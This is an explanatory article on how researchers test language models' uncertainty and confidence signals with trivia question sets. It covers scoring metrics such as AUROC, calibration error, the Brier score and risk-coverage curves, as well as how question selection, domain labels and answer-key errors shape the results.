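# Testing language models' uncertainty measures on trivia questions from many subject domains

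## What the test does and how its result is scored

A language model is a program that generates text, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have proposed many uncertainty signals, which are numbers that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. A signal can be a percentage that the model writes on request, a number computed from the probabilities the model gave to each word, or a measure of how much the answers vary when someone repeats the question. Reversing the scale, so that a high value means "probably right", turns the signal into a confidence. Many tests treat uncertainty and confidence as two ends of one scale, but *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses "uncertainty" for the spread of possible answers to a question and "confidence" for one particular answer.

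An uncertainty measure is useful only if it is high when the model is wrong and low when it is right, and trivia questions are an easy way to test this. A researcher asks the model hundreds or thousands of factual questions with known answers, marks the replies, and checks whether the wrong ones tend to have higher uncertainty than the right ones. If the questions come from several domains (subject categories such as music, law or geography), the researcher can repeat the check within each.

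### Why correctness stands in for uncertainty

Anyone can look up the longest river in France, but not how unsure a model should have been about it. Psychologists had the same problem with people. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that a probability expresses an internal state, and that the world contains no correct value to compare it with. A researcher can, however, check whether the statement given that probability was true, for example by reading a rain gauge the day after someone forecasts rain.

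We learn almost nothing from one such check, since statements with a probability of 0.7 should turn out false three times in ten. Testing a judge's probabilities therefore takes many checks. To take their example, if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the judge's numbers.

Correctness is an imperfect substitute for the model's actual certainty. If a model finds a right answer and a wrong one equally plausible and picks between them at random, it will be right half the time, and a signal that accurately reports its uncertainty will be scored as mistaken each time it guesses right. A model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, with no sign of uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed their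 signal to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They did not expect it to catch consistent errors learned from training data. Their test counted both kinds of error, so they treat their scores as a lower bound on how well the signal detects confabulations. Correctness is a reasonable substitute for someone who relies on the answers, since an error does the same damage whatever its cause, but it is weaker evidence for claims about what happens inside the model.

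The substitute also requires that someone can tell right from wrong easily and without much dispute. This is hard with long replies, which can contain dozens of separate claims. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives this as the reason for its set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single, indisputable answer that should not change over time. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, likewise chose question answering partly because summaries would need expensive human marking. Trivia is also convenient because it requires recall and very little reasoning, so a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks a fact or has learned it wrong. In a long calculation, a wrong answer might come from a slip at any step.

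The questions must be hard enough that the model gets some wrong, because otherwise there are no errors for the uncertainty measure to detect. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that accompany some of their question sets because recent models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

### One question from start to finish

Farquhar and colleagues include among their examples a quiz question about which European country has fado as its national music. The answer key (the reference answers supplied with the question set) gives "Portugal". Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, in the version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), also answered "Portugal".

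To obtain the signal, the researchers had the model answer each question ten more times, grouped the replies by meaning, and computed the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies are spread across the groups. The repeat answers printed for fado all name Portugal, so they form one group and the uncertainty is as low as it can be. A grader (a person, a matching rule or another model) then compares the first reply with the answer key and assigns a correctness label, in this case "right". The question thus yields one data point, a right answer with low uncertainty.

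When the researchers asked for the function of a protein called STARD10, the model named a new function on each attempt. Its main answer was wrong, so the uncertainty signal was high, as it should be. On another question, the model gave the correct date, 1 October 1998, for the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, but one of the repeat answers had only the year. The sorting procedure put that reply in a separate group, which made the signal high even though the main answer was right. A score for the signal has to weigh successes like the first two examples against failures like this one, over the whole set of questions.

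### From weather forecasts to language models

The method is much older than language models. Lichtenstein and colleagues trace it to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each marked with a number for how sure he was. Those marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those marked as doubtful 78.7%. Laboratory work followed in 1957, when the psychologist Joe Adams flashed words at ten subjects under gradually increasing light and asked how confident they were in each guess. He told them that about 60% of the answers they gave a confidence of 60 should be right, an explanation that would still work today.

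General-knowledge questions came into regular use in the 1970s. In 1973, Hazard and Peterson gave forty members of the US armed forces 50 questions with two options, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and asked how probable it was that the chosen option was right. The subjects were substantially overconfident, and later groups in Oregon and Britain produced very similar results. By 1989, such items were known as "almanac questions". *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) uses that name and cites a 1977 experiment in which subjects were on average 72.4% certain of their answers and 63.8% of the answers were correct.

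Signal detection, a separate line of work, studied how well listeners pick out a sound from noise. Researchers used listeners' confidence ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which depends only on the order of the ratings. They found that verbal categories worked as well as probabilities, and calibration dropped out of their literature after the mid-1960s. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is now the usual score in tests of language models' uncertainty measures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

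Small studies of calibration in language models appeared in 2020 and 2021. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, reported an early large-scale test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to the reply "True". They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, using thirty sampled answers per question as training data. On quiz questions held back from training, these predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864.

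A year later, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a widely used quiz set. The model answered about half of them correctly, and semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of 0.83. Ten sampled answers to a question had 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong, and counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues extended the comparison to six models and five question sets. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the probability of "True". The same year, OpenAI asked its models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. Tests since then have covered more models and given more detail by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROC for 33 models in each of six domains.

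### Ranking, calibration and abstention

Users need different things from a signal depending on how they will use it. An editor with 500 machine-written answers and time to check 50 wants to see the likeliest errors first. For that purpose, the signal must rank wrong answers above right ones, but its numerical scale doesn't matter. Researchers call this property discrimination. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity, a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to machines.

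Someone who acts on a figure such as "70% sure" needs it to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of all answers given with 70% confidence are right.

An operator may instead want a system to abstain from answering questions it would get wrong. The operator then cares how many errors the system avoids for each question it leaves unanswered. This depends on both the ranking and the share of answers that were right to begin with.

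### AUROC

Eight invented answers are enough to work through all the scores. The fado answer can be the first of them.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

AUROC tests the ranking. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, $R$ for the set of right answers and $W$ for the set of wrong ones, with $n_R$ and $n_W$ members. Then

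$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Four right and four wrong answers make 16 pairs. The right answer at 0.95 comes out ahead in all four of its pairs. The one at 0.9 is ahead in three and ties in the fourth, for 3.5. The answer at 0.8 is ahead in three and the answer at 0.6 in two. The total is 12.5, and 12.5/16 = 0.78.

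The share of pairs also equals the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, one first accepts only the most confident answers, then lowers the threshold step by step, plotting the share of right answers accepted so far against the share of wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues reverse the direction in their sentence defining AUROC, making the correct answer the more uncertain of the two, but their results make sense only if the incorrect answer is the more uncertain one, as in the usual definition.

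AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its value does not depend on how many of each there are, but its precision does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares several signals on 99 TriviaQA questions, of which the model DeepSeek answered 90.9% correctly, leaving nine errors. The percentage DeepSeek wrote beside its answers scored 0.956 and its probability of "True" scored 0.920. A single wrong answer could produce that gap by moving past about thirty right ones in the ranking. A test over several subjects is further complicated because many of the pairs compare answers from different subjects, such as music and law.

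### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To see whether the numbers are true probabilities, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A plot of one against the other is a calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated signal follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the plot into one figure:

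$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. If the eight answers are split into two bins of four, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the lower bin has 0.55 and 0.25. The gaps are 0.14 and 0.30, and ECE is their average, 0.22. Because both bins are overconfident, this equals the difference between the mean confidence of all eight answers, 0.72, and their accuracy, 0.50. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, their gaps partly cancel in the overall difference but not in ECE.

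ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same eight answers have an ECE of 0.37, since most bins then hold one answer and the gaps are large by chance. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces bins with a smoothed curve. Because methods differ, a small difference in ECE between two papers means little.

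A more basic weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when a signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A signal that assigned 0.5 to all eight answers would have an ECE of zero, because half of them are right. For this reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports ECE with AUROC and the Brier score rather than interpreting it alone.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

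$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

with $y_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The eight answers score 0.24, and the wrong answer at 0.9 alone supplies two fifths of that, 0.81 out of a total of 1.92 before the division by eight. The score rewards honest numbers. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the signal reports $c$, the expected penalty is

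$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $c=q$. The remainder, $q(1-q)$, is the price of not knowing the outcome, and no choice of $c$ removes it.

Calibration and ranking both enter the Brier score, and a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Group the answers that share the same confidence $c_g$, let $n_g$ be the size of a group and $a_g$ its share of right answers, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy overall:

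$$\text{Brier}=\bar a(1-\bar a)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g(c_g-a_g)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_g n_g(a_g-\bar a)^2$$

The first term depends only on how many answers are right. The middle term measures miscalibration, and the last one, resolution, measures how far the signal separates groups of high accuracy from groups of low accuracy. For the eight answers the sum is 0.250 + 0.178 − 0.188 = 0.240. Groups of one or two answers are far too small to make the separate terms trustworthy, but in real data the terms can show differences that the total score does not. Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 almanac questions to 62 people in China and 44 in the United States. The average Brier scores were nearly the same, 0.226 and 0.220, but the Chinese group's judgments discriminated better between right and wrong answers, while the American group's were better calibrated.

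A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as the level of chance, which is the score for a constant confidence of 0.5. When a model is usually right, a higher constant can score much better. DeepSeek's probability of "True" had a Brier score of 0.132 on the 99 questions above, which is better than 0.25 but worse than the 0.083 that a constant confidence of 0.909, the model's accuracy, would have scored with no information about individual questions. A low Brier score is also trivial to achieve when a model is almost always wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues note of small models on programming problems.

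### The risk-coverage curve

For abstention the natural picture is a curve of errors against questions answered. Suppose a system gives only those answers whose confidence is at least $t$. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t],\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}$$

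At full coverage, the eight answers have a risk of 50%. If only the four most confident answers are kept, three are right, so accuracy rises to 75% and risk falls to 25%. Keeping even fewer answers does not always reduce risk further. The top three include the wrong answer with confidence 0.9, so risk rises to 33%. Risk falls to zero only when the answer with confidence 0.95 is the only one kept.

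The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For the eight answers, it is 0.31 with the tie at 0.9 split evenly. A random order would average 0.50, and even a perfect order would give 0.18, because the higher levels of coverage include wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy instead of risk and call the area AURAC. They warn that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's overall accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing signals on one model than to comparing models.

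A measure can have the better average across refusal rates and still be less accurate at some of them. In a separate experiment on short biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4, the paper's measure had the better area under the curve overall. But once the system refused the most doubtful 20% of claims, the probability of "True" gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest. An operator who plans to refuse that many claims should check the curve around that refusal rate.

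### Same order, different numbers

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the confidences, not their size. Squaring the confidence of each of the eight answers, or taking its square root, preserves the order and so changes neither measure. The last row of the table gives every answer the same confidence for comparison.

| Confidences | Mean | ECE, two bins | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, top four |
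|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 75% |
| Squared | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 75% |
| Square roots | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 75% |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.50 | 0 (one bin) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% on average |

Squaring the confidence scores removes most of the overconfidence, while taking roots makes it worse. Neither changes how well the scores rank the answers. The constant signal has the best calibration in the table but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

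In real signals, too, good calibration and good ranking do not always occur together. DeepSeek's probability of "True" averaged 0.776 on answers that were right 90.9% of the time. It was badly underconfident but still ranked the answers well. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) classes five models as discriminative but miscalibrated, though its threshold for discrimination is an AUROC of only 0.60. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and concluded that good calibration does not necessarily bring a good ranking of errors.

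Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, chose the constant that minimised ECE on 1,000 questions, and treated AUROC as unaffected because scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence. This is strictly true when each question has two options. With four, as in their test, answers of similar confidence can change places, because the rescaled confidence also depends on how the other options share the remaining probability. Poor ranking has no comparable remedy, because no rescaling that keeps the order can move a wrong answer below a right one. Lin and colleagues therefore put ranking first and leave overconfidence to be solved afterwards.

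Some signals have no probability scale. Semantic entropy, for example, measures spread, and a value of 1.2 does not correspond to any percentage. Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to the Brier score partly because a model assigns probabilities to particular strings of words, and nobody can add up every possible wording of the right answer. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) object that the field has neglected calibration as a result. They convert groups of equivalent answers into confidences that sum to one, so that calibration can be measured.

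Calibration also matters for abstention when an operator fixes the threshold in advance. For example, an operator might have the system answer only when its confidence is at least 0.8, hoping that at least 80% of its answers will be right. With the original confidences, the system answers four of the eight questions and gets 75% of those right. With their square roots, it answers five and gets 60% right, and with their squares, it answers three and gets 67% right. The risk-coverage curve is the same in all three cases, but the 0.8 threshold corresponds to a different point on it each time. An operator who has graded answers can choose the threshold from the curve, but one who doesn't has to assume that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

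## Choosing the questions and dividing them into domains

All of these scores depend on which questions are used. The same model can look well calibrated on one set and badly overconfident on another, and an uncertainty measure can do worse in music than in law simply because the answer key for the music questions has more mistakes. Most researchers use an existing set instead of writing their own questions, so they also inherit the choices its makers made.

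### Where the questions come from

TriviaQA is the oldest of the sets in common use. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered 95,956 questions with answers that enthusiasts had written for human players on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Natural Questions consists of searches people typed into Google. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, turned it into a short-answer test by dropping the supporting documents and any answer longer than five tokens (words or parts of words), which left 3,610 questions for testing. They point out that quiz writers, unlike people searching the web, know the answer and tend to leave hints. One TriviaQA question, whose answer is Ozcot, asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

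Two sets from 2022 are already divided into categories. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made by a program that inserted names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into templates. Each template covers one of 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. PopQA also records the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, so researchers can separate famous subjects from obscure ones. Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) paid American crowd workers to write the 20,000 questions in Mintaka, which cover eight topics. Most of these questions require a further step, such as counting or comparing, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

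Leading models now make few mistakes on the oldest question sets. In 2024, OpenAI described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated. Researchers still use both because smaller models get many of the questions wrong and because they can compare new results with years of published ones.

OpenAI built SimpleQA as a harder replacement for earlier question sets. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) had one hired trainer write each question and another answer it independently, and kept the question only if the two answers agreed. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google later reduced the set to 1,000 questions and published it as SimpleQA Verified.

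Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, used an automated agent to write the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience from authoritative publications. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose these fields for their economic weight and distinguish the questions from "trivia style" knowledge. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, by contrast, took the 8,640 French questions of TriviaRoomQA from a free quiz site, and they also offer 3,300 of them in five other languages.

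MMLU, the usual multiple-choice alternative, is more like an exam than a trivia quiz. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice tests for medical licensing.

| Set | Questions | Origin | Domain labels | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 | Quiz websites | None | Smaller models, comparison with older results |
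| Natural Questions (short answers) | 3,610 for testing | Google searches | None | Smaller models, questions people really asked |
| PopQA | About 14,000 | Templates and Wikidata | 16 relations | Famous against obscure subjects |
| Mintaka | 20,000 | Crowd workers | 8 topics | Equal topics, but more than recall |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Hired trainers | Topics added by ChatGPT | Hard questions, with known faults |
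| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Cleaned SimpleQA | As SimpleQA | Leading models |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | Automated agent | 42 topics in 6 domains | Leading models, professional knowledge |
| TriviaRoomQA | 8,640 in French | Quiz website | 288 topics in 24 categories | Detailed comparison, multiple choice |
| MMLU | 15,908 | Exams and courses | 57 subjects | Multiple choice, uneven answer key |

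Multiple choice makes grading easy, but it also lets a model get questions right by chance, so AUROC can differ between domains even when the uncertainty signal is equally good in both. Suppose a signal gives high confidence whenever the model can answer the question and the same low confidence whenever it picks at random among four options. In a domain where the model can answer 60 questions out of 100, it picks at random on the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. The signal is the same for those 10 answers as for the 30 wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.93 rather than 1. In a harder domain where the model can answer only 20 questions, it gets 20 more right by chance and 60 wrong, and AUROC falls to 0.75.

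### Who decides what counts as a domain

Dataset creators can choose the domains before anyone writes a question. Each Mintaka worker received a topic, such as movies or geography, and wrote five questions on it. This makes the labels fairly reliable, but they are broad, since a "history" question could be about ancient Egypt or the Second World War. Mosolova and Seddah started from 30-question quizzes, each on a narrow topic, and grouped the topics into categories. Narrower topics describe a subject better but contain fewer questions. AA-Omniscience, for example, has an average of 143 questions per topic and 1,000 per domain.

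After the SimpleQA questions were written, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT sort them into topics. The largest were science and technology (858 questions), politics (709) and art (550). A question about a physicist's birthplace could reasonably go under science or geography, and ChatGPT decided where such questions went. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) later used the same categories in *KoSimpleQA* for 938 questions about Korean culture.

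TriviaQA and Natural Questions come without subject labels. Joshi and colleagues use "Wikipedia domain" and "Web domain" to describe where they found the supporting documents. Anyone who wants results by subject must label the questions, usually with a language model, and should check a sample by hand. Mosolova and Seddah used a Llama model to label each of their questions by continent and time period, checked a sample by hand, and warn that individual labels may be wrong. Random labelling errors mix the domains and make them look more alike than they are.

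Some categories do not describe any subject. MMLU has one called "miscellaneous". *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) leaves it out of an analysis of 4,272 models because its questions are too varied to form a domain. The "other" category makes up 14% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, and an AUROC for it would be hard to interpret.

Questions can also be divided by how widely known their facts are, which subject labels don't control for. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted Wikipedia articles in nine languages by the number of other languages that have a matching article. Articles with no match supplied the "language-specific" domain, and those with the most matches supplied the "general" one.

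### Dates, names and numbers

Domains also differ in the types of answer their questions have. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates, 24.1% people, 15.3% numbers and 9.9% places. These types are unlikely to be spread evenly across domains, since geography has more places and sport more numbers. Suppose a model gets 60% of names right and 30% of dates, whatever the subject. It will score 54% in a domain with four names to every date and 36% in a domain with four dates to every name. The gap comes only from the mix of answers, but a reader might conclude that the model knows less about the second subject.

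The type of answer also affects the signals. In the BSkyB example, semantic entropy rose because one of the repeated answers gave only the year instead of the full date. A one-word answer has no part to leave out, so a domain full of dates would produce more false alarms than a domain of one-word answers. A yes-or-no question allows only two answers, which limits how much the repeated answers can vary.

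The same problem affects comparisons between whole question sets. Joshi and colleagues examined 200 TriviaQA answers and found that about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, mostly names and ordinary nouns, and only 4% were numerical. Almost half of SimpleQA's answers are dates or numbers. If a signal does worse on SimpleQA, the difference in answer types may be part of the reason, along with the harder questions.

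In PopQA, the relation determines the type of answer. Questions about directors always have a person as the answer, so a poor result could come from either the subject domain or the answer type. Models can also guess the answers for some relations. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models can infer a nationality from the form of a name, and that they often give the most common answer when there are few options, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy on the country relation was high even for questions about obscure entities.

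Mintaka is the best set for separating the effect of topic from the effect of question type. Every topic has 250 questions of each of eight types, such as counting, comparison and yes-or-no, along with 500 that workers wrote freely. With other sets, a researcher can partly control for question type by comparing, for example, questions about dates in music with questions about dates in politics, although this leaves fewer questions for each comparison.

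### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues removed more than three quarters of the questions in SimpleQA. Their steps are a useful checklist because most of the faults they looked for could also distort the result for a single domain.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | | 4,326 |
| Allow each source page only once | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
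| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Respect website owners' limits on AI use | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types, then topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Remove conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Give numeric answers an accepted range | 0 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 73 | 1,000 |

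The largest cut was to questions that shared a source page. A model that has learned the page may get all of them right, and an error on the page can make the reference answers to all of them wrong. A hundred questions from thirty pages therefore provide less evidence about a domain than a hundred questions from a hundred pages.

To find near-duplicates, the team compared questions first by meaning, using numerical representations from a language model, and then by shared words. They found 119 questions, or 2.7% of SimpleQA, about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Suppose all 119 fell into a geography domain of 400 questions, and a model answered them and 81 others incorrectly. The Colombian questions would then appear in 60% of the pairs of right and wrong answers that determine the domain's AUROC. A signal could get a high AUROC for geography mainly by assigning low confidence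 to the Colombian questions, or a low one by assigning them high confidence.

The team dropped 809 questions because the owners of the source websites had asked AI companies not to use their pages, not because the questions were poor. Dropping them can still change a domain. If sports sites restrict access more often than encyclopaedias do, the remaining sports questions will come from a different kind of source.

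The questions were then balanced by topic and answer type, because a large topic dominates any result for the whole set, and too many answers of one type can make a domain look weak. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test on new models, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that dates now make up 22% of the answers. Politics is the largest topic at 18%, while history has only 5%, or about 50 questions.

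The team then removed 145 questions because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, after a third trainer answered 1,000 of them. One question had two right answers because an exhibition had shown John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce in two different years. The 145 removed questions were 12% of those left at that stage, although a conflict between sources does not always mean that the answer key is wrong.

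A wrong key turns a confident right answer into an apparent confident error. Let $A$ be the AUROC under a perfect key, and let $f$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. If these answers have the same confidence as other right answers, the test will show

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=(1-f)\,A+\tfrac{1}{2}f$$

because comparing one right answer with another is a coin toss. Suppose $A$ is 0.85 and the key wrongly rejects three right answers out of 100. If the model really got 50 right, 3 of the 53 answers marked wrong are mistakes in the key, and AUROC falls only to 0.83. If the model got 95 right, the mistakes are 3 out of 8, and AUROC falls to 0.72. The same key thus becomes less suitable as models improve.

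Wrong keys can also be concentrated in a few subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all questions are faulty, but 57% of the virology questions they checked were, and about 30 of those 100 had a wrong answer in the key. When they counted only the sound questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on virology rose from 60% to 91%. An uncertainty test on the original virology questions would have marked many correct answers wrong. An average error rate for a whole set is therefore little help to someone comparing subjects.

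Replacing exact numbers with accepted ranges removed no questions but raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. In the last step, the team discarded questions that all their leading models answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve. This lowered Gemini's score to 55.6.

### Questions chosen because models miss them

SimpleQA had a difficulty filter from the start. Trainers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Ko and colleagues applied a similar rule with four models from different companies. Haas and colleagues filtered for difficulty several times. For instance, when they chose among questions that shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed.

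Discarding questions that a model answers correctly leaves a higher share of errors to study, but it distorts calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence gets 700 right. Discarding half of those leaves 350 right answers and 300 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to about 54%, so the model looks overconfident by about 16 points, although it has not changed.

The effect on AUROC depends on which right answers are removed. Suppose the same model gives half of its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%. It is still perfectly calibrated, with 450 right answers at 90% confidence and 250 at 50%.

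| Questions kept | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Half of the right answers discarded at random | 350 | 300 | 54% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Half discarded, most confident first | 350 | 300 | 54% | 59% | 0.56 |

Discarding right answers at random leaves AUROC unchanged, because the remaining ones are a representative sample of the originals. Discarding the easiest questions removes the right answers that the signal separated best from the errors, so the AUROC of a useful signal drops almost to chance. Real filters probably fall between these cases, since questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others. SimpleQA was also difficult for models that had no part in the filtering. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models, and the best one answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared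 with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

Even a well-calibrated model would therefore have shown some of the overconfidence that OpenAI found on SimpleQA. To work out how much, one would need the questions that the trainers threw away.

A filter can also be stricter in some domains than in others. To balance the topics, Haas and colleagues cut the oversized ones down to their hardest questions. Science and technology was one of these, so its remaining questions may be more strongly selected for difficulty than those in a topic that lost few. If a model looks more overconfident about science than about music on this set, the filter may explain part of the difference.

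### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued about this effect in people during the 1990s. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people's confidence matches how often they are right about the world they know, and that they seem overconfident because quiz writers pick misleading questions. For example, Rome is farther north than New York, which surprises most people, so a quiz writer is more likely to ask about that pair than about Berlin and Rome.

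In one experiment, 80 students in Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They were 66.7% confident on average and got 52.9% right. The same students judged which of two German cities had more inhabitants, for 300 pairs drawn from 25 randomly chosen cities. They got about 72% of these right, and their overconfidence was close to zero. In 1994, Peter Juslin reported a similar result for randomly sampled questions.

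The students' estimates of their total scores fit this explanation. On the 50 selected questions, their estimates were off by only about one on average, even though their confidence in individual answers was much too high. On the city questions, they underestimated their score by about nine in every 50. They seem to have expected a quiz to be hard.

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so difficulty alone could explain the difference. Their subjects were overconfident on three topics about US states, answering 68%, 51% and 49% of the questions correctly.

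A later review, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), tried to separate the effects of difficulty and selection. It compared 95 results from selected questions with 35 from random samples. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. The review then compared only hard sets with matching accuracy, averaging 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the gap, although the studies also differed in other ways.

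Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so when people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the set looks harder and the people look more overconfident. In their own random samples, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy gained. After they corrected for this artefact and for the limits of the confidence scale, the figure was 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. The same artefact will affect any plot of a language model's overconfidence against its accuracy by domain.

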